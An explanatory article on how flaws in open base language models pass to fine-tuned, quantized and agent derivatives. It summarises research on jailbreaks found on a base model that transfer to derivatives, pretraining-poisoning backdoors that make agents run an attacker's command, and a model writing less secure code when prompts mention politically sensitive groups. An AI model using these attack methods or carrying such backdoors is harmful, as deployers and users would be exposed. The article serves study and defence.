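# How flaws in AI models carry over into the systems built on them

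## How are AI systems built from existing models, and what can go wrong on the way?

Training a large language model from scratch takes vast amounts of text and computing power, so most developers of AI products start from a model that someone else has released, called the base model. They train it further on their own examples, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or connect it to other software. Any model or system made from the base model is a derivative, and the chain of models behind a given model is its lineage. A flaw can enter at any point in that chain, and a later step can pass it on or undo an earlier fix.

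### From raw text to a working product

Take an invented case: a laboratory trains a language model, and a pharmacy chain turns it into an assistant for its staff.

A laboratory begins with pretraining. A training program gives the model text and has it predict the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. A fairly small model has about eight billion weights. The resulting pretrained-only model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. It will also often continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one.

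After pretraining, the developer trains the model again, first on instructions paired with good replies and then, usually, on judgements about which of two replies is better. Part of this is safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Safety training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate component.

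The laboratory then releases the model, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access or by publishing them for anyone to download. Once it has published the weights, it cannot correct a mistake in other people's copies.

The pharmacy chain downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a few thousand staff questions with approved answers. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a grid of weights W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, and training changes only the two thin grids B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The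 chain can store this addition, called an adapter, as a small file and detach it later. Training so few numbers can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because the product BA can shift every entry of W.

The chain wants the assistant to run on ordinary shop computers, so it quantizes the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the model's eight billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so in the simplest schemes the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, with a separate scale for each small block of weights. The rounding causes small changes throughout the model's behaviour, and nobody chooses exactly where they occur.

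Last, the chain connects the model to its stock database and its email. The model still produces only text. A surrounding program looks for text in an agreed format, such as a request to check a stock level, carries out the action, and feeds the result back as new input. A model that acts through tools in this way is called an agent. A mistake in its text can now cause an email to be sent, and its input can include emails from strangers.

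Developers can also derive one model from another by distillation, which trains the new model on the outputs of the existing one. Typically, a small model learns from the answers of a large one. The two models need not share any weights.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. It usually requires models that have the same design and are derived from the same earlier model, and it can produce a working model with no further training.

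### How many models share an ancestor

Reuse of this kind is now the normal way to publish a model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 3 million public ones, and over 170,000 of these build on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the site's autumn 2026 survey, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The number of models built on Qwen depends heavily on how they are counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. In August, Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure above 300,000.

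Shares are somewhat safer to compare than totals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. It counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Among new derivatives of the tracked models, the Qwen family's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. A flaw common to the Qwen family could affect most of the derivatives that developers now publish, at least by this count.

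Models can also descend from one another over many generations, nearly 40 in some recorded lineages. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including 191,072 from a parent model to a fine-tuned child. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization, and only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own. The map includes only links that uploaders declared, so the real number is larger.

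Most of these models see little use. On Hugging Face, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a news report on Hugging Face's summer survey. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor guide to how many people a flaw would affect.

People often download copies of a model that someone other than the original laboratory prepared. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage base models. One community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed form, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. All these figures describe models with published weights. Companies also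 build on closed models through the owner's servers, and those derivatives appear in no public registry.

### What counts as a flaw

In software security, the main public catalogue of security holes defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Much of what goes wrong with AI models doesn't fit this definition. For example, the pharmacy assistant could give worse advice to patients with foreign names without anyone breaking in or anything leaking or crashing.

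*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a proposal for reporting problems in AI models, defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This covers biases and unsafe answers as well as security weaknesses. Not every wrong output is a flaw, because developers and users expect a statistical system to make some mistakes. In the paper's example, a developer learns almost nothing from one email that a spam filter misses, but a simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. For many flaws, the evidence has to be how often the behavior occurs over many trials, though some outputs are bad enough that one is sufficient.

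The definition depends on someone having written down what the model is for. This information is usually in the model card, the document that accompanies a published model. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that roughly 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that indicates they were automatically generated. For many derivatives, it is therefore hard to say what is outside the intended scope.

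### Why there is no faulty line to correct

When a program has a classic security hole, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible, such as a step that copies data without checking its length. She adds the check, and everyone who installs the update gets the fix.

A model has no such line. It computes each reply from billions of weights, and it uses the same weights for replies on unrelated subjects. If it overstates a child's dose, no one can find the one weight responsible and correct it. Cattell and colleagues note that dealing with a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture, or redefining what it is for, the last of which does not change the model's behaviour.

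Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* that pretraining datasets are too large and opaque for anyone to find and remove all the bad material, and that repairing its effects without retraining from scratch is very hard.

Developers usually fix a flaw in one of two ways. They can train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, which changes the weights and may change other behaviour too. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a second program that checks requests or replies and blocks the bad ones. A filter is easier to understand and replace, but it isn't part of the weights, so a company that downloads the weights gets no filter unless it installs its own.

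### Inherited, returned or new

The worry that flaws spread through reuse predates today's chatbots. In 2021, a large group at Stanford University gave the name "foundation models" to models that others adapt for many purposes. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) observed that almost all leading language systems of the day were adapted from a few models such as BERT and T5. They wrote that improving one of those models could benefit everything built on it, but that relying on so few also created single points of failure, since any flaws "are blindly inherited by all adapted models".

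This was more a forecast than a measurement, and "all" was too strong. Elsewhere in the same work, they wrote only that systems "might" inherit the biases of a few models. Chen and colleagues cite an early result that a fine-tuned model has about a 50% chance of inheriting certain security weaknesses.

A flaw in a derivative model can be inherited, returning or new. An inherited flaw was already in the base model and still shows in the derivative. A returning flaw had been fixed but reappears after a later change. A new flaw was absent from the base model, and the later change created it. The pharmacy chain can fix a new flaw by changing its own training examples, but an inherited one probably affects every other company that built on the same model.

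A tester cannot tell these cases apart by testing the derivative alone. The tester has to run the same prompts, under the same settings, on the base model before the fix, the base model after the fix, and the derivative made from the fixed model. The invented figures below give the share of test prompts that each version of the pharmacy assistant's model fails.

| Behaviour | Base model | Fixed model | Derivative | Explanation |
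|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates safe doses for small children | 22% | 21% | 23% | Inherited |
| Helps a customer alter a prescription | 60% | 3% | 41% | Returned |
| Pushes the chain's own brand when asked for a neutral comparison | 1% | 1% | 18% | New |

The last column of figures shows three problems but not where they came from. The fixed model's figures show that the dosing errors were present before the chain began. The other two problems both start low in the fixed model and end high, so only the unfixed base model's figures can distinguish them. Those figures show that the base model already helped with altered prescriptions, while the brand promotion appeared later.

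Small differences in such a table mean little, because with 200 prompts per version, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 21% and 23%. It is also common for a flaw to be partly inherited and partly returned. If the prescription row had read 60%, 20% and 45%, the fix would have been partial from the start, and 20 points of the derivative's 45% failure rate would count as inherited and the other 25 as returned.

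The fix is often the safety training that a model receives before its release. In that case, the "before" version in the first column is the pretrained-only model, and the released base model is already fixed. If the chain had been built on an old copy that never received the fix, its 41% would be inheritance, even though it looked like a return. Readers therefore need to know the chain's lineage before they can interpret the numbers.

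Outsiders often cannot run the full comparison. Companies that serve closed models may replace one version with the next without users noticing, and Cattell and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem after a repair. A low number in the derivative column also does not prove that the flaw is gone. Chen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for a particular task can hide the effects of bad pretraining data without removing them, so a flaw may remain in the weights without appearing in the test results.

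## Does a weakness found in a base model still work against models made from it?

A weakness found in a base model often still works against models made from it, at rates that depend on the kind of weakness and on the later training. Chen and colleagues use the term "catastrophic inheritance" for serious harm in an application that traces back to flawed pretraining data. By their definition, the harm depends on both pretraining and later adaptation, so the original flaw alone does not determine the outcome. Inherited flaws also cause problems outside security. One study they cite found that wrong labels in pretraining data always hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of input after fine-tuning, and also hurt it on familiar kinds once more than 10% of the data was mislabeled.

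The paper's 50% figure for inherited security weaknesses is less reliable than it appears. The paper attributes it to a single 2022 study, and its summary table changes "approximately" 50% to "at least" 50%, which would make inheritance the usual outcome. More recent experiments measure one weakness at a time, and their results range from almost zero to more than 90%.

### Jailbreaks found on the public base model

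A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose an outsider wants to jailbreak the pharmacy chain's assistant but cannot download its weights, or even send it a prompt and read the reply. She does know which public model the chain started from, and she can study her own copy for as long as she likes. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much studying such a copy helps an attacker.

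Tan and colleagues started from eight public chat models with seven to thirteen billion weights, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The paper calls these models "pretrained", but all of them had already had safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each one separately on five ordinary datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics), which gave five derivatives per base model. Plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, failed almost every time on both the base models and the derivatives. That check matters because fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and a jailbreak would then seem to carry over when the derivative had only become easier to misuse.

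An automated search then looked for jailbreak prompts using the base model only, and the researchers tried the results on the derivatives. Another AI model judged whether each reply was harmful. They scored the outcome with the transfer success rate:

transfer success rate = prompts that work on both the base model and the derivative ÷ all prompts tried

The transfer success rate is calculated over all the prompts tested, including those that never worked on the base model. If 50 of 100 prompts break the base model and 40 of those also break the derivative, the rate is 40%, even though 80% of the working jailbreaks carried over. A low rate can therefore mean that the weakness did not survive fine-tuning, or that the search found few prompts that worked on the base model.

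The table gives average transfer success rates over the five derivatives, for 100 harmful requests from a standard test set.

| Base model | Standard search, base model only | Standard search, full access to the derivative | Search designed for transfer, base model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
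| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

The standard search was between roughly a third and just over half as effective with a copy of the base model as with full access to the derivative. The search that Tan and colleagues designed for transfer did better than the standard search with full access on all eight base models, though a different existing method with full access still beat it on four of them. Three generic methods that didn't use any model's weights never exceeded 25.4%.

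The weakness also survived other kinds of adaptation. Derivatives made with LoRA were as vulnerable as fully fine-tuned ones, or slightly more so. Further training on human preferences lowered the rates by 5 to 13 points, to between 54% and 76%. On two models with 70 billion weights, the rates were between 52% and 64%, but the researchers adapted those only with LoRA, which freezes the original weights, so full fine-tuning at that size could give different results. The main experiments also used light fine-tuning, with a single pass through each dataset. Varying the number of passes and the size of the training steps changed little, but the experiments didn't measure models trained much further than this.

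Some of this carryover may come from weaknesses that chat models share whatever their lineage. To test this, Tan and colleagues took prompts found on each base model and tried them on derivatives of the others. The prompts usually worked best on derivatives of the model they were found on, though prompts from Qwen 7B did better against a DeepSeek derivative than against Qwen's own. Many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%, so a good part of the success shown in the table probably doesn't depend on the particular base model. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs is the effect of lineage, and it varies widely. Prompts found on Llama 2 13B worked 62% of the time on its own derivatives and about 37% of the time on those of other models.

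### The same pattern in image models

Hu, Gu and colleagues had reported a similar result for image models a year earlier, in *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024). They studied CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with descriptions. Many image systems use the part of CLIP that processes pictures. Using CLIP alone, the researchers worked out alterations to pictures that people would hardly notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The same altered pictures misled more than 20 systems built on CLIP, across four tasks.

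The damage differed by task. Under the strongest attack, systems that locate objects kept on average 29% of their normal score on object types they had trained on, but only 14% on other types, for which they depend almost entirely on what CLIP learned. Systems that answer questions about pictures kept 67%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems often guess from the wording of the question and so rely less on the picture.

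Transfer is harder with language models than with image models for several reasons. An attacker can slightly change every pixel in an image, but can change a prompt only by whole words or pieces of words. In the image experiments, any wrong output counted as a success, but a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, which safety training is meant to prevent. Fine-tuning can also change every weight of a language model. Tan and colleagues adapted three techniques from image research, and two of them never got above 12% on the test set in the table. One of these two relies on certain layers staying nearly unchanged during fine-tuning, but the researchers found no such layers in the Llama 2 derivatives they examined.

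### Predicting which jailbreaks will carry over

While a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and predicts that a property is present if the total, w·h + b, is above zero. If a classifier this simple can detect a property, the layer's numbers already contain it in a fairly direct form.

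Tan and colleagues trained probes to separate jailbreaks that carry over to derivatives from those that work only on the base model, using only the base model's internal activations. The training labels came from four derivatives, and the researchers tested the probes on a fifth. For Llama 2 7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from around the fifteenth layer onwards, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common outcomes. They did about as well when the fifth derivative had been trained on mathematics and the other four had not.

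An outsider can therefore guess fairly well which jailbreaks will work on a model she has never used, although she first has to make some derivatives of her own to learn from. The researchers think jailbreaks transfer because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's internal organisation in place. A prompt that moves the base model's activity away from the patterns that accompany refusal would then do the same in the derivative. A probe alone shows only a correlation, but the search designed for transfer steered towards the directions that the probes had found, and its higher rates suggest that these directions contribute to transfer.

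The defence in the paper starts from the same idea. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges the base model's weights without changing any of its outputs. This is possible because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, a simple layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each number separately. If the company shuffles the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same order, the result stays the same for every x. The company also rescales numbers in the parts of the model that relate words to one another, with matching changes that cancel out.

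This defence cut the transfer success rate from 69.6% to 18.2% on derivatives of Llama 2 7B, and from 89.0% to 31.2% on derivatives of DeepSeek 7B. Tan and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The best of six existing defences lowered the rate for Llama 2 7B derivatives only to 54.6%, and a filter for unnatural-looking text had no effect.

The size of the improvement is puzzling. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives the same replies as the public one, even to jailbreaks. All of the protection must therefore come from fine-tuning taking a different course from the new starting point, and a single light pass seems short for that. Other researchers should repeat the result before companies depend on it. The method also relies on keeping the rearrangement secret. When the researchers simulated an attacker who guesses it at random, the best of ten guesses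 reached 29.9% on average across three base models.

### Hidden behaviours and why clean training can miss them

Unlike the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, a backdoor is planted in a model on purpose. It is a hidden behaviour, added during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Fine-tuning on clean data has no direct reason to remove one. When the pharmacy chain trains on its staff questions, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce a total error:

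L = −Σ log p(approved answer | question)

The sum in L covers only the chain's own questions, none of which contain the trigger, so L doesn't depend on how the model responds to the trigger. A backdoored model answers ordinary questions normally, so its error on them is no higher than that of a model without a backdoor. The hidden behaviour can still change by accident, because the model uses the same weights for everything, but how much it changes has to be measured by experiment.

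*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made this concern widely known. The researchers used fine-tuning to plant hidden behaviours in language models and found that the behaviours could survive standard safety training on clean data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) points out, as the main limitation, that the behaviours were planted entirely after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. In later attempts to repeat the result on public models, safety training removed some planted behaviours and left others.

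Pretraining data is easier to reach because much of it comes from the open web. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to seven billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% malicious documents, then used clean data to turn them into chatbots. They tested four behaviours separately. Three appeared only with a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the private text in the model's prompt, and obeying harmful requests. The fourth was a bias that needed no trigger, such as always preferring one brand of printer or getting a chosen fact wrong.

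Gibberish, prompt leaking and the bias all persisted measurably in the finished chatbots. Gibberish was the most persistent. It appeared in up to 100% of replies to prompts containing the trigger, and it survived even when malicious documents made up only 0.001% of the training text. Obedience to harmful requests did not persist.

### How many documents does it take?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a backdoor takes about the same number of documents in a large model as in a small one, rather than a fixed percentage of the training text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models trained on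 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

These tests used models that had only been pretrained, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns such a model into an assistant. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a planted behaviour from pretraining into an agent. They trained models of three sizes from scratch, with malicious documents again making up 0.1% of the text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing.

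In the largest agent, with four billion weights, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that a user's request might naturally contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, which favors the attacker. Clean training barely affected the success rate with the natural trigger, which was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

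The problem was worse in larger agents. With the natural trigger, the final rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The biggest commercial models are far larger than any of these, and it is unknown whether the trend continues at that scale.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agents never ran the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. After pretraining, the poisoned four-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, against 58.3% for a clean one. The backdoor was also hard to see in the pretrained-only model, which had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It emerged only after the first stage of clean training. A tester who compared only the outputs of the two versions would have called it a new flaw, although it was already in the pretrained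 model's weights.

The two studies of document counts do not quite agree. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents at 0.1% of the text. When they cut this to 2,500, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and a run with more poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so chance plays a large part at this level. Still, a few hundred documents appear to be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a model that has only been pretrained, but far too few to plant a reliable action that lasts until the model becomes an agent.

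### When planted behaviours fade

Continued training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. As they continued pretraining the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger worked less and less often. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how the malicious examples had been mixed into the earlier training, but three cases were too few to establish a general pattern.

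Training on human preferences had a much stronger effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests when a certain phrase appeared. Altering 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. After preference training on unaltered data, with either of two common methods, the backdoor almost never worked in any of the four models tested.

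However, the backdoor became effective again when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, with an amount that had little effect on its own. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without erasing it. This report calls that a returning flaw. The researchers used more malicious data to bring it back, so the experiment does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would do the same.

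Preference training all but removed this backdoor but left the one in the command-running agents at 91.3%, even though the clean preference data in both experiments came from the same public collection. In that collection, people compared chatbot replies, many of them to harmful requests, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used the same collection, and obedience to harmful requests was the only behaviour that failed to persist in their experiment. The behaviours that persisted, such as producing gibberish or running a command, appear on everyday requests.

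This suggests that clean training works against a hidden behaviour when it covers the kind of request on which the behaviour appears, even if the trigger never occurs. The experiments also differ in other ways, including when the behaviour was planted, so none of them tests this idea on its own. If the idea is right, the pharmacy chain's fine-tuning offers little protection, because a few thousand questions about stock and doses cover only a small part of what the assistant can do.

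### From one generation of models to the next

Weaknesses can also fade because a vendor replaces the model. In 2023, many chatbots that refused a harmful request in English would answer it in a language with little training text. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) cites a study from that year in which translating requests worked 79% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4. Harmless questions were affected too. Chen and colleagues cite an 18.12% drop in accuracy when GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, answered medical questions in languages other than English.

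Said and Sani tested three leading models of late 2025 in English and in Hausa, a major West African language. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on local crimes such as fraud and gun-making, and phrased each one four ways in both languages, making 240 prompts per language for each model. An AI model scored the replies, and human experts checked a sample.

| Model | Safe replies in English | Safe replies in Hausa |
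|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 37.1% | 44.6% |

Two of the three models were no less safe in Hausa than in English. The third, GPT-5.1, was 14.6 points less safe in Hausa, and it comes from the vendor whose model had the well-known problem in 2023. With 240 prompts per language, chance is unlikely to explain that drop, but it could easily explain Gemini's small difference and perhaps Claude's. Gemini showed no clear gap partly because it did so badly in English. Across all three models, 64.8% of replies were unsafe. The phrasing of a request mattered much more than its language, with safe replies ranging from 15.6% to 57.2% across the four phrasings.

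This is at best suggestive evidence that the weakness is fading. Said and Sani tested no older model and used different requests from the 2023 study, so the two results can't be compared directly. A result from a single language is also weak evidence about the hundreds of others with few speakers online.

A newer generation of a model is not necessarily derived from the older one. The vendor may train it from scratch, with new data and new safety training, and may not disclose what it reused. If the new model lacks the weakness, the pharmacy chain benefits only if it rebuilds its assistant on that model.

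## When does a flaw in the base model cause harm in a particular application?

A flaw that survives adaptation causes harm only if the application triggers it. The pharmacy assistant could have a strong stereotype about surgeons for years without affecting anyone, because staff ask it about stock and doses. Before choosing a base model, a developer wants to know whether its score on a general test predicts anything about her product. Researchers first studied this question for social bias, and two papers from 2022 gave answers that appear to conflict.

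### Bias before and after fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained-only model from the same generation as BERT, for two tasks. The first was to guess a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. The second was to flag toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

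For the first job, they measured bias in the base model by comparing sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse":

bias for an occupation = log(p_she ÷ π_she) − log(p_he ÷ π_he)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the sentence with that pronoun, and π is the same probability when the occupation is hidden. π corrects for one pronoun being more common overall. In the fine-tuned model, they compared how often it recognised real surgeons whose biographies had used "she" with how often it recognised those whose biographies had used "he". The biographies no longer contained the pronouns, so the model could infer gender only from other words.

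Altering the base model hardly changed the bias of the fine-tuned model, even though the two models' bias scores were correlated. The correlation was 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 for the toxicity task, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. After an algorithm had removed much of RoBERTa's gender association, the fine-tuned model still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons. A version that started from random weights, with no pretraining, had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the original, with a correlation of 0.93 between them.

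Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in women's share of the biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the recognition of women relative to men. Reducing bias in the base model by as much as the algorithm had for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. The bias scores of the base model and the fine-tuned model were correlated mainly because the same stereotypes appear in both the pretraining text and the biographies.

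The other paper, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), studied image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. It found that biases often survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on 485 photographs of each animal with no people in them. The presence of a person in a photograph still strongly affected whether the fine-tuned classifier labeled it "dog" or "cat".

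The same happened with biases that nobody had planted. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, associate a yellow circle with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on a set of small pictures that included no tennis balls, then drew yellow circles on the test pictures. The classifier's answers shifted heavily towards one category. A classifier trained from scratch on the small pictures showed no such shift.

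### Why the two results are compatible

Salman and colleagues explain the survival of bias with a linear classifier, the same kind of weighted sum as Tan and colleagues' probes. For an example x with correct label y, one step of fine-tuning changes the weights w by an amount proportional to

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the weighted sum w·x into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the size of the error, so every change to the weights is a multiple of a training example. Suppose the third input records whether a yellow circle is present, and its weight is 2.0. If no fine-tuning picture contains a yellow circle, the third entry of every x is zero, and the weight stays at 2.0 however long the training lasts. The first picture with a circle then gets the old treatment. A backdoor can survive clean training for the same reason.

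Real networks share weights between features, so the protection is less complete. When Salman and colleagues retrained every layer instead of only the last, a planted bias carried over less strongly, and in several network designs it mostly disappeared.

The two papers differ in whether the fine-tuning data covered the associations the base model had already learned. The biographies contained plenty of evidence about gender and occupation, and that evidence replaced whatever RoBERTa had learned before. The fine-tuning pictures contained no evidence about people or yellow circles, so the old associations stayed. One of Steed and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They removed every comment that mentioned certain identity groups from the toxicity data. The pretrained model kept its pattern of bias and labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, while the version that had started from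 random weights lost the pattern.

Salman and colleagues removed a planted bias tied to a yellow square by retraining all the layers on data in which the square appeared equally often in every category. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the bias barely changed. The square is a single feature, whereas gender shows in many words of a biography, and balancing the totals leaves those words in the same contexts.

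The pharmacy chain's few thousand staff questions will probably override the base model's behavior on stock and doses. If patients' names rarely appear in those questions, the model will probably keep any tendency to treat foreign names differently.

How a developer reduces bias in the base model also matters. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced bias with an extra round of fine-tuning and found that the model was still less biased after they fine-tuned it for other tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that reducing gender bias inside newer language models similarly made their later decisions measurably fairer. The algorithm Steed and colleagues tested changed only how the model represents words, which may not be enough for the improvement to last.

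### Applications that only add a prompt

Many products now involve no fine-tuning. The developer writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leaves the weights unchanged, so no new training data overrides what the base model learned.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple studied this case in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), using four models of between 7 and 70 billion weights. They gave the models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They then measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Earlier studies, including Steed and colleagues', had used different measures for the base model and the application. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for both, and suspect that using different measures explains some of the earlier conflict.

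Across 40 occupations, the bias in the model's raw word predictions correlated at 0.94 or higher with its bias after prompting. In a separate question-answering test, bias by age carried over just as closely, but bias by nationality (0.42 in the weakest case) and sexual orientation (0.47) carried over much less closely.

Bias can shrink even when the correlation is high. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Something close to this happened with the largest model, Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9%, while that of Falcon 40B barely changed, from 29.5% to 28.2%. A test of the base model can therefore predict which groups a prompted application will treat worse, but it can't reliably predict how much worse. Bias was also likely to carry over in this study because each model's weights stayed the same and only the way of asking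 changed.

### Political words and insecure code

A flaw can also appear in a task that seems unrelated to it. The security company CrowdStrike found an apparent example in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights that many developers use for programming. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

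The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the code, for example a financial institution based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human expert on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of cases.

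In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt didn't describe the customer. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for them.

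Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which may then have made its code worse. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted, so its training clearly affected how it responds to that name. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

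The published figures don't rule out more mundane explanations. Any odd and irrelevant detail might distract a model from its task. CrowdStrike also tested neutral descriptions, such as "based in the USA", and ran the same requests on Western models, but it published neither set of rates. The gap for Tibet could also be due to chance. Each description accounts for 250 answers, and if the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or three or four times among 120 descriptions. Chance gaps would be no more likely for politically sensitive names than for others, so the full list of results would do much to resolve the question.

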